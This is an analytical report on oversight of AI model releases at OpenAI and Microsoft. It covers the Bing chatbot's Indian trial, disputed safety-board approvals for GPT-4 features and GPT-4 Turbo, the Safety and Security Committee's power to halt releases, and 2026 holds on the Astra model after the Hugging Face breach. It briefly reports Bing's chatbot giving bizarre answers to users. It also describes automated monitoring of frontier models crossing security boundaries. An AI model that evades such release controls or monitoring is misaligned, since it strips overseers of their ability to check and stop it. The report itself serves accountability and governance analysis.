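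It is less certain whether the 2022 rules required such approval. The employee's use of the word "breach", the New Yorker's description of the review as "required" and Microsoft's conduct in February all suggest that they did, but no published text of the rule from that time confirms it.

### The launch of February 2023

The Indian trial and the launch that followed it raise different problems, though people sometimes conflate them. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running an early version of it for five weeks, as Fortune (2023) reported. Nobody disputes which model the preview used, and Microsoft had made it available to the public before OpenAI, its developer, did.

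OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft to wait. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned of the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. The Journal's unnamed sources said OpenAI thought the model needed more training and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time. Microsoft went ahead, then limited conversations to five turns after the chatbot gave bizarre answers.

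If the report is right, Microsoft ignored good advice from OpenAI, but doing so broke no approval rule. OpenAI was speaking as a supplier, and its agreement with Microsoft let each company sell the technology independently. According to Shaw, the joint board did approve this launch. OpenAI could have urged delay even as the board, on which it presumably had members, gave its approval. The board may have looked mainly for severe dangers, such as help with weapons, and left rudeness and false answers to Microsoft's product team. Or OpenAI's engineers may have been more cautious than its representatives on the board. However, Shaw's statement is the only evidence of the approval, and it came in the same remarks as the denial that Microsoft later withdrew.

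Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the Indian test too. It appears to be the only outlet to report this, and it has probably applied OpenAI's warning about February to the Indian test by mistake. The distinction matters because preventing a repeat of February would require the companies to make OpenAI's advice binding or widen what the board examines. Neither change would have helped in India if Microsoft never submitted the model to the board.

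### What the board did once it knew

Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing to stop the wider rollout is the only explicit account of its reaction. The claim is probably second-hand, like the rest of his story, but he did not say how he knew. Hilton's remark that the episode was "ignored" is consistent with it, although it is unclear whether he meant by OpenAI's management or by its directors.

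It is also unclear when the board learned of the tests. Kokotajlo said it found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. If he meant the forum posts of late 2022, the board knew about the missing approval before February and let the same chatbot launch anyway. If he meant the newspaper stories of February 2023, the preview was already running, and the wider rollout that the board failed to stop was the opening to everyone in March. In that case, if Shaw is right, the board approved the preview without knowing that Microsoft had already run the model in India.

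In the first version, the board failed to use its authority. It could have refused to consider the February launch until Microsoft explained the trial, which would have hurt Microsoft far more than a complaint about an experiment that was nearly over. In the second version, the failure came earlier, because nobody gave the board the facts it needed. The board may instead have looked into the trial, judged the harm to be slight and seen no reason to hold up a product that it had since reviewed. Minutes of its meetings from that winter would show which explanation is correct. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to describe every occasion on which one of its products had bypassed safety protocols, and a full answer would have had to include this trial.

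## What counts as sign-off, tested on GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo

Two other disputes at OpenAI concern whether the Deployment Safety Board had given its approval. In late 2022, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three additions to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. The following year, according to Murati, he told her that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of the model, from the safety board's review. Even if both accounts are accurate, neither shows that OpenAI released anything without approval. Elon Musk's lawyers alleged that OpenAI did so with GPT-4 Turbo, but Murati's testimony suggests otherwise.

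### What "approved" can mean

Sign-off requires a recorded decision, although people use the word "approved" more loosely. Suppose a safety board agrees on 10 March that a company may let its model send emails for customers. The company has approval from then on, and anyone who can read the minutes can check what the board agreed to and on what conditions.

Now suppose a manager told the company's directors on 1 March that the safety board had already approved the feature, when it had not. If the company waited until 10 March to launch, the manager misled the directors, but the company did not release the feature early. The directors may still have stopped asking about the feature while the board was deciding.

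If the manager instead claimed that the feature was exempt from board approval, that would be harder to check, because the minutes would show no decision whether the feature was exempt or someone had evaded the board's review. To find out which, a colleague would have to find the rule on what the board reviews and ask whoever has the authority to interpret it.

The company might also launch on 1 March and get the board's agreement on 10 March. Approval after the fact can show that the feature was safe enough, but for nine days customers would have faced a risk the board had not examined. Refusal is also harder after launch, because the board would have to take the feature away from people who are using it. A board with power only over future releases could not withdraw it at all. A year later, an executive could truthfully say that the board had approved the feature, and a listener would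 have no reason to suspect that the approval came after launch.

### Three enhancements and one approval

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on Altman, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the committee, presumably the Deployment Safety Board, had approved only one. The summary gives no further details about the enhancements, but if they were controversial, people at OpenAI had probably already argued about them, and approval would have mattered more than it would for a routine change.

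Hagey, as summarised, does not say that either of the other two enhancements reached users before the safety board approved it. That is unlikely to have happened by the time Altman spoke, because OpenAI did not launch GPT-4 until March 2023 and the public had no access to it before then outside Microsoft's Indian trial. The board still had months to review the remaining two enhancements. It may have approved them before the launch, or OpenAI may have dropped them or released them without approval. The allegation is therefore that Altman claimed an approval that did not exist. Alleging an unapproved release would require further evidence, such as the date each enhancement went live.

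Altman may have made an honest mistake. Some members of the safety board could have told him informally that they had no objection, or he could have assumed that a decision about GPT-4 covered everything built on it. A written sign-off that names the version and the features would rule out both misunderstandings. But whether he lied or was careless, he misinformed the directors, who had the power to overrule him. A director who believes the safety board has approved all three enhancements has little reason to ask about them before launch.

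Toner has made the wider complaint herself. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said that Altman had on multiple occasions given the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" at the company, which made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes were working (Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). Her statement is first-hand, because she was one of the people Altman was briefing, but it was not sworn, and the passage Meyer quotes doesn't mention the three enhancements. Jurors at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit also heard from Toner, according to Fortune (2026). Sworn testimony from her on how she found out about the missing approvals would be stronger evidence than the account in the book, especially if she had read the safety board's records. The precise count, one approval out of three, suggests that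 she or someone else had a list to check.

In response to the interview, OpenAI said it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. It cited an outside review's conclusion that the directors did not dismiss Altman over "product safety or security" or the pace of development. That conclusion doesn't address Toner's complaint, which is about what Altman had told the directors beforehand. Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer believe him, even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous.

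Toner also said that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT in November 2022 without warning its directors. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner had given much the same account two years earlier. The directors objected to not being told about the launch. No sign-off was missing, at least from the safety board, since OpenAI has said that GPT-4 was the first deployment eligible for that board's review.

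### The exemption claimed for GPT-4 Turbo

Murati gave more direct evidence in a recorded deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No". She had asked Jason Kwon, whom OpenAI hired as general counsel in 2021 and who later became chief strategy officer. His account and Altman's "were not the same thing", she testified, so as a precaution she made sure that the model went through the board.

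Peters describes the model only as one of OpenAI's GPT models. The name GPT-4 Turbo comes from the deposition of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was on its board in 2023, where lawyers used it when asking him about the same episode.

Murati's "No" was about what the lawyers had decided, which leaves open whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. Neither company has published a rule for new versions of an approved model, so one could reasonably argue either side. A cheaper version of a model the board had already approved might be no more dangerous than the original, or the retrained model might behave differently in ways that only testing would reveal.

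Altman and Kwon may also have honestly misunderstood each other. Lawyers often give provisional views with conditions attached, and Altman might have taken one as final. He might also have spoken to a different lawyer. Murati evidently doesn't think it was a misunderstanding, but she is relying on two men's accounts of a conversation she wasn't part of. Kwon's version has reached the public only through her. A message Kwon wrote at the time would be the best evidence of what the legal department had decided. His testimony would also help, although he still works for Altman.

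Murati's response was a sensible way to deal with a doubtful exemption, because she did not have to work out who was right about the rule. If the review was unnecessary, OpenAI lost some time, but skipping a necessary one would have meant releasing the model without approval. The safeguard worked, though, because one executive doubted the chief executive's word and asked a lawyer. An organisation can't count on that each time, so it would be safer to require that a claimed exemption reach the safety board in writing, with the name of the person who granted it.

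The story has already become less exact in the retelling. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, wrote that Altman told Murati the lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the safety board. A reader could easily conclude that the model did bypass it. The article cites The Verge's report, so it is not a second source for the testimony.

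### Whether GPT-4 Turbo went out without a review

The day after jurors watched Murati's deposition, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo based his questions on facts he expected to prove, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that no review was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

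Schizer's answer is useful on the principle and fits the case against approval after the fact, but it isn't evidence of what happened to GPT-4 Turbo, because he was assuming the facts. Molo's contention is an allegation by a lawyer for one side, and Murati's testimony supports only half of it. She said that Altman's statement about the lawyers was untrue, but also that the model went through the safety board. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility when they cross-examined him, so they can't easily dismiss her as unreliable on the review.

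Both accounts could be right if the review came late. Murati's reported words include neither the date of the review nor the safety board's decision. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023. If customers had the model before the safety board finished, OpenAI released it without approval, and any approval came afterwards. "Without a safety review" would then be a fair description of the first few days or weeks. Murati more likely intervened before the launch. People usually argue over whether a model needs a review while they are preparing to release it, and "made sure" suggests she still had time to prevent a mistake. Molo may also have had evidence that the press did not report.

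Sutskever's deposition, taken in October 2025, doesn't settle the matter. In 2023 he had compiled a 52-page memo about Altman for OpenAI's independent directors, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Although written at the time, the memo is not clearly a second source, because Sutskever testified that all the screenshots in this section had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, he said he didn't know. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said he had thought he knew at the time, but only at second hand, which he called "an invitation for further investigation", and that he now realised he had not known.

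The directors apparently relied on Murati as well. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's account, thezvi notes that their information came largely from her and that they felt unable to disclose this when they dismissed Altman. Murati, the memo and the directors' suspicions about GPT-4 Turbo should therefore count as one source. The directors could have asked the safety board for its decision on the model, and they would have learned more from that than from screenshots of executives discussing it.

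There are still good reasons to believe Murati. She now runs a rival company, which gives her a motive to damage OpenAI, but the memo shows that she had made the accusation by November 2023, before she left and before Musk sued. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal. That makes it less likely that she invented the accusation to harm him.

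Tasha McCauley testified more broadly, in her own deposition, that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Piedmont Exedra's report lists her concerns as resistance to oversight, lies and worries that senior leaders had raised. Her testimony makes it more plausible that the directors received false assurances about approvals, but as reported it doesn't mention the three enhancements or GPT-4 Turbo.

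### How strong each allegation is

Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath, so sworn testimony deserves more weight than a remark to a journalist, but it is only as reliable as the witness's knowledge. When Sutskever discussed GPT-4 Turbo under oath, he was repeating what Murati had told him. Similarly, a screenshot may prove that someone sent a message without proving that the message was true.

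| Allegation | What it would amount to | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements | Approval claimed | Insiders' accounts in Hagey's book | Second-hand |
| The safety board had approved only one | Two approvals missing when he spoke | What Toner learned, as Hagey reports it | Second-hand, though records may support it |
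| OpenAI released the other two before approval | Unapproved release | None in the summary of Hagey's account | Unsupported |
| Altman told Murati that lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo | Exemption claimed | Murati's deposition, and screenshots she supplied in 2023 | Sworn and first-hand |
| The lawyers had given no such exemption | False claim of exemption | Murati on what Kwon told her | Sworn, but second-hand as to the lawyers' view |
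| GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety board | Approval given, if the board agreed before release | Murati's deposition | Sworn, with no reported date or result |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Unapproved release, or approval after the fact | Molo's contention | A lawyer's allegation, which Murati's account contradicts unless the review came late |

The evidence is strongest for the claim of exemption and weakest for the two allegations of an unapproved release. Murati's testimony also makes the story about the enhancements somewhat easier to believe, because in both cases Altman reportedly gave colleagues a reason to think that the safety board didn't need to do anything more. But her testimony can't prove that story, and the same small group of people at OpenAI may have supplied much of the evidence for both.

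### Altman's reply and the limits of the verdict

Testifying on 12 May, Altman defended his honesty in general terms, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Musk's motive is a good reason to be cautious about his lawyers' allegations, but it has less bearing on Murati's accusation, which predates the suit. A specific reply would have to identify the lawyer who told Altman that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, or explain why Murati misunderstood him. Eddy's question about whether Altman had supported the review suggests one possible defence, that he never tried to prevent it, but neither a lawyer's question nor Molo's contention is evidence.

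Musk claimed in his lawsuit that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose and improperly become a for-profit company. He wanted damages, a reversal of the conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. The safety board came up because Altman's honesty and OpenAI's commitment to its mission were in dispute. A jury could believe everything Murati said and still reject Musk's claims, or find in his favour without accepting Molo's version of the GPT-4 Turbo launch, so a verdict for either side doesn't establish whether the model had approval when customers first received it. Either company could settle that question by publishing the safety board's dated decision.

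## The written powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has published far more about its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) than about the Deployment Safety Board. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that sets out some of the committee's powers, including the power to require OpenAI to halt a release. The committee had less power under OpenAI's earlier texts. In May 2024 it could only advise, and from September 2024 it could delay a launch, though perhaps only together with the full board of directors. Almost a year after the agreement, OpenAI's own release procedure still let the chief executive make the final decision, which the board could reverse.

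### From advice to a power to delay

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) predates the committee. It made the chief executive or a designee the "default decision-maker on all decisions", and the board could "reverse a decision" or order a different course. In one of its two hypothetical cases, staff find that a newly trained model is dangerously persuasive. In the other, they forecast that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. Both times, management accepts the safeguards that its advisory group proposes, the board does not overrule the decision, and work continues. OpenAI gave no example of the board stopping a launch that management wanted. It promised to send the directors a monthly report and the relevant documents without being asked, which would have helped them notice a bad decision in time.

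OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May and made it responsible for "making recommendations to the full Board" on critical safety and security decisions. The committee could only advise, and the board kept the power to reverse decisions. Altman was one of the four directors on the committee, so he would have been advising the board on whether to reverse his own decisions. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness and security.

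The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards and recommended, among other changes, that it become more independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the committee's new structure and powers in September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the new list of members did not include Altman. The committee would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches, with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". It would also approve a new safety framework with criteria for launches.

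The board had granted these powers a day earlier, on 15 September, by unanimous written consent, meaning that all the directors signed a resolution instead of voting at a meeting. OpenAI has not published the resolution. The one passage that later became public gives the committee the job of "overseeing and reviewing" safety processes. That passage does not mention delay, though the rest of the resolution may.

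In April 2025 OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework and left out the authority to delay, along with the promises of monthly reports and unrequested documents. The new passage on oversight copies the 2023 wording almost exactly, but the committee replaces the board in the sentence about reviewing decisions and requiring reports. The next sentence still gives "the Board" the power to reverse a decision. Someone at OpenAI evidently edited this passage with the committee in mind, so the division may have been deliberate, with the committee investigating and the full board acting, but it could equally be careless drafting. Under this version, the chief executive makes "all final decisions", including decisions to change the framework itself, which the committee was supposed to approve.

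OpenAI's 2026 texts did not clearly correct this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, refers readers to the 2025 procedure for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. Management must present material updates of the new framework to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for approval. In August, when OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of it dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, attributed the urgency of its safety work to the Hugging Face breach, Astra and rapid progress in its research. A month later, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found that the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was still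 in force. That version mentioned neither the split between the nonprofit and the company nor the committee's power to halt a release.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its 2025 restructuring, because they supervise charities and a nonprofit controlled the business. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an agreement with that nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. It lets the committee "require mitigation measures", up to "halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee could instead order more tests, a smaller group of users or better monitoring.

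The committee may halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't track persuasion as a severe risk, so a model that was very good at manipulating people could pass every threshold. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The committee could halt the release in either case. Without this clause, management could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had met the thresholds.

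OpenAI told California that the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority. If so, the committee already had it in October 2025, although OpenAI's published texts had described only a power to delay. Either the unpublished resolution of September 2024 gave the committee more power than the announcement described, or OpenAI had used "delay" to include a full halt.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained the same commitment in nearly the same words. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists it among the conditions for her Statement of No Objection and calls the committee a "critical decision maker" on safety and security. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that under the deal the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role," including a right to control safety procedures.

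The memorandum also requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. This right may be stronger than the power to halt. If a launch is such an action, the committee can stop a model by withholding approval.

Several details cast doubt on this reading. The clause refers back to a description of safety "processes and practices", so the committee may have to approve OpenAI's testing rules but not each launch under them. The right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, when the published procedure gave final decisions to the chief executive. The word "effective" is ambiguous too, since a committee that can halt any release could be said to have approved whatever it lets through. The contract would probably settle the question. OpenAI had to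 give California a copy, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company has revealed nothing about the right, including whether it remains in place.

The committee oversees the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates". These include OpenAI Group as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up those shares. Because the nonprofit does not control Microsoft, nothing in the memorandum would let the committee stop Microsoft from launching a model it already had. The committee could perhaps stop OpenAI from giving Microsoft a new model, depending on the two companies' contract.

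When deciding safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore can't oppose a halt on financial grounds. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director could argue in good faith for a launch because waiting would deprive people of a useful model.

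### What starts a review and who can end it

The six questions about a body's power have better answers for this committee than for the Deployment Safety Board, but large gaps remain. No published text requires OpenAI to submit every new model. In September 2024 OpenAI promised to brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases", a phrase it used again in February 2025 without defining it. Management presumably decides which releases are major. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the information its directors get, but this helps only if management has told the directors about the model.

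The memorandum doesn't define a release either. The phrase "models or AI systems" suggests that a new product built on an old model counts as one. It is unclear whether a limited trial like Microsoft's in India, or a feature that OpenAI adds after launch, would also count. The framework treats significant new features as deployments that may need fresh assessment, but it gives the committee weaker powers than the memorandum does.

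Under the power to halt, OpenAI can release a model unless the committee orders a halt. A broad approval right would require OpenAI to wait until the committee approved the release. OpenAI has published no deadline for the committee to decide and no rule for what happens if its members can't agree.

The memorandum lets the committee "require" measures, so management can't override the committee. It is less clear whether the company's board can, because the memorandum has no procedure for settling safety disagreements between the board and the committee. It does have one for disputes over staff and resources, in which the nonprofit's board has the final say. The drafters may have thought that safety needed no such procedure because a refusal from the committee would end the argument. But the company's board and the committee could still disagree about whether a matter concerns safety at all.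 For example, the company's directors might regard a change in the chatbot's personality as a product decision, while the committee thought it would endanger vulnerable users. If the directors then ignored an order from the committee, the nonprofit's board could remove them, although most of the same people sit on both boards.

The nonprofit's board might also overrule its own committee, because it created the committee's powers by resolution and a board can usually change one resolution with another. OpenAI's promise that the committee "will continue to have" its authority suggests that the board can't take that authority away, but OpenAI must give advance notice of any material change to it, which implies that some changes are possible. The most sensible reading is that the board may adjust the details after giving notice but would breach the agreement if it removed the power to halt.

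An easier way around the committee is to replace its members. The memorandum requires the chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but it has no rule for appointing or removing the other members. The nonprofit's board presumably chooses them. The board could replace members who insisted on a halt without changing the committee's formal authority, so it might not even have to notify California.

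### How long the terms last and who can enforce them

The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. But its terms let the nonprofit appoint the company's directors only while the nonprofit holds the Class N shares. The length of the separate contract on the approval right is unknown.

The nonprofit must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Changes to the committee's authority require "advance notice", but the length is unspecified. OpenAI need only send amendments to the approval contract "promptly", so California could receive one after it had taken effect. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes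 in corporate governance.

Neither state has a stated right to be told about a planned release, or about an order from the Safety and Security Committee that management has ignored. California's officials can meet members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior people from the company every quarter. The memorandum does not provide for meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members would be the first to know if management had defied it.

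If California learned of a breach, it could sue in the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides have accepted. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply, but the memorandum sets no penalty and doesn't require OpenAI to withdraw a model released in breach. The nonprofit is the only party on OpenAI's side, so a case about the company's conduct would probably have to allege that the nonprofit failed in its duty to control the company. California also has broader powers over charities. Its attorney general relied on OpenAI's information when he decided not to object, and he reserved all his rights, so he could argue that false information had undermined that decision.

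In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, has promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", according to Not For Private Gain. The memorandum gives users, employees and the committee itself no right to sue, so they have to rely on the attorneys general.

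Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He was objecting to the nonprofit's conduct, so better drafting would not resolve his concern. But the weak notice rules make it more serious, because the attorneys general would struggle to tell whether the committee was failing to use a power or had no reason to use it.

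### If management wanted to launch tomorrow

Suppose OpenAI's management plans to release a model tomorrow morning, but the committee decides tonight that the biology tests were inadequate. The full board does not meet until next week.

| Reading of the committee's power | If the committee objects tonight | If the committee stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| It advises or reviews, and only the board can reverse (May 2024, and the 2025 framework) | The launch goes ahead unless the board intervenes | The launch goes ahead |
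| It can delay, but only jointly with the board (September 2024, narrow reading) | The launch goes ahead unless the board holds an emergency meeting and agrees | The launch goes ahead |
| It can delay by itself (September 2024, broad reading) | The launch waits until someone judges the concerns addressed | The launch goes ahead |
| It can require a halt (October 2025) | The launch stops | The launch goes ahead |
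| The company needs its approval (October 2025, broad reading of the approval right) | The launch stops | The launch waits |

The meaning of "along with the full board" matters a great deal in practice. If the committee and the board each have the authority to delay, the committee's four members can stop the launch with a phone call. If they must act together, the committee has to bring in the other directors, including Altman, by nine o'clock. The memorandum supports the committee's separate authority, because its clause on the power to halt names the committee and not the full board. The 2025 framework weighs against it, because it gives all final decisions to the chief executive. The memorandum is a signed agreement with a state and should prevail over a policy that the company can rewrite, but the employees preparing the launch are more likely to follow the policy.

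The September 2024 announcement leaves open who judges whether a concern has been addressed, and how much weaker a delay is than a halt depends on this. If management can judge this itself, it can announce just before the launch that it has redone the tests and release the model on time. A halt avoids this problem because the committee doesn't have to name a condition that management could claim to have met.

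Kolter later testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models. On paper, a request is weaker still, but the phrase could describe either a polite order or a request that management was free to refuse. If the committee had the power to require a halt, management had little reason to refuse a request for one.

The texts are also unclear about what happens if the committee objects an hour after the launch. "Halting the release" could mean stopping a rollout that has begun, or only preventing one that has not. The committee can probably use its authority to require "mitigation measures" to make OpenAI switch the model off. The board's power to reverse decisions clearly covers this case, although the directors would have to meet first.

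### Training and internal use

The committee's clearest powers concern releases, but some of the texts also apply before release. OpenAI applied its 2023 framework to training runs and promised not to develop a model further if its risk remained critical after safeguards. The 2025 version covers important AI agents that only employees use, and it requires safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical threshold. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards. In both versions, management decides whether to stop, and the board can reverse the decision.

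OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. Not For Private Gain points out that the company placed Astra at that threshold in cybersecurity without having updated it. The committee could still examine the protections OpenAI had chosen for Astra, but the framework contained no standard to compare them with.

Under the California memorandum, the committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment", which clearly includes training. It is less certain whether the committee can stop a training run. A pause in training would be a "mitigation measure" in the ordinary sense of the words, and the approval right might cover the decision to continue. But the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release, and OpenAI could argue that stopping a training run is a more drastic step that it never agreed to. The committee would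 have a good case if it asked for better monitoring during training, but a weaker one if it ordered a run stopped.

In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient for research, internal use or release "may be" reviewed with its internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. It did not explain who decides whether the committee sees a particular case.

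## What is known of the committee's use of its powers

Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models, which would mean it has used its powers at least once. That wording leaves unclear which models were involved and whether management complied. The clearest account of the committee's part in a particular launch concerns o1, in September 2024. For later launches, OpenAI has mostly credited its own advisers and leadership, and the holds it announced in 2026 appear to have been management's decisions. No public evidence shows that OpenAI released a model without a sign-off it needed from the committee.

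### The review of o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. Four days later, OpenAI wrote that the committee had reviewed the company's criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment. OpenAI's launch post had already mentioned a review by the committee, so the review probably came before the release.

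This is good evidence that the committee saw the relevant results, but it is little evidence of the committee's power. The board did not give the committee authority to delay releases until 15 September, three days after o1-preview was released. Before then, even a unanimous vote for o1 would have been advisory, and Altman might have cast one of the votes.

OpenAI also promised that the committee and the board would keep receiving regular reports on current and future models, and on what its monitoring found after release. If OpenAI kept that promise, the committee has had information about every important model since, though it may not have made any decisions in response.

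### From the open-weight models to GPT-5.6

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone could download. It had delayed the release in July because, Altman said, it needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. According to the model card, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model stayed below the "High" threshold. The committee may have asked for the extra tests, but Altman presented the delay as the company's own choice.

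OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after the open-weight models. It treated the reasoning version as High capability in biology, as a precaution, and again cited its advisory group on the safeguards. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had set up the committee to advise on safety decisions as its models reached "each new level of capability", and both launches fit that description. The committee was therefore probably briefed on them, though I know of no published decision by it on either.

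GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026, reportedly needed outside permission. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI launched it after official authorities approved it. Those authorities are outside the company, so their approval is not evidence of what the committee did.

### What Kolter would and would not disclose

Kolter spoke to the Associated Press in November 2025, a week after OpenAI announced its agreements with California and Delaware. In the interview, which The Independent published as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He also said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

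Kolter's refusal to answer does not show whether the committee had ever objected to anything, or how often. A chair who wants to keep decisions confidential has to refuse the question every time, even when there is nothing to hide. If Kolter had answered "no" in 2025 and declined to answer a year later, people would have concluded that the committee had stopped something in between.

His testimony about formal requests is more informative, but it could refer to anything from a few extra days to finish a test to a serious dispute that delayed a model for months. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee dealt with the "entire swath" of safety and security issues, including the effect of chatbots on people's mental health, so the requests may have concerned something other than weapons or cyberattacks.

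Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's appointment in the same article. He said the commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, or could turn out to be words on paper. Kolter's testimony makes it less likely that they are only words on paper, but ruling that out would require an example of management obeying an unwelcome request.

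### The restrictions on Astra

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the first of that year's holds. OpenAI immediately paused some use of its frontier models in its research clusters, in runs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while staff tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

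Astra had not taken part in the breach, but on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its safety testing and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. As of 18 August, engineers had still not moved many of Astra's workloads to more secure systems.

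When OpenAI's automated monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No board committee could realistically meet that deadline, so it makes sense to leave this decision to staff. But these employees work for management, which can presumably change the rule or replace them.

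The largest training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical threshold and wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks. It now believed the safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, explained the model's abilities to reporters. At first, OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

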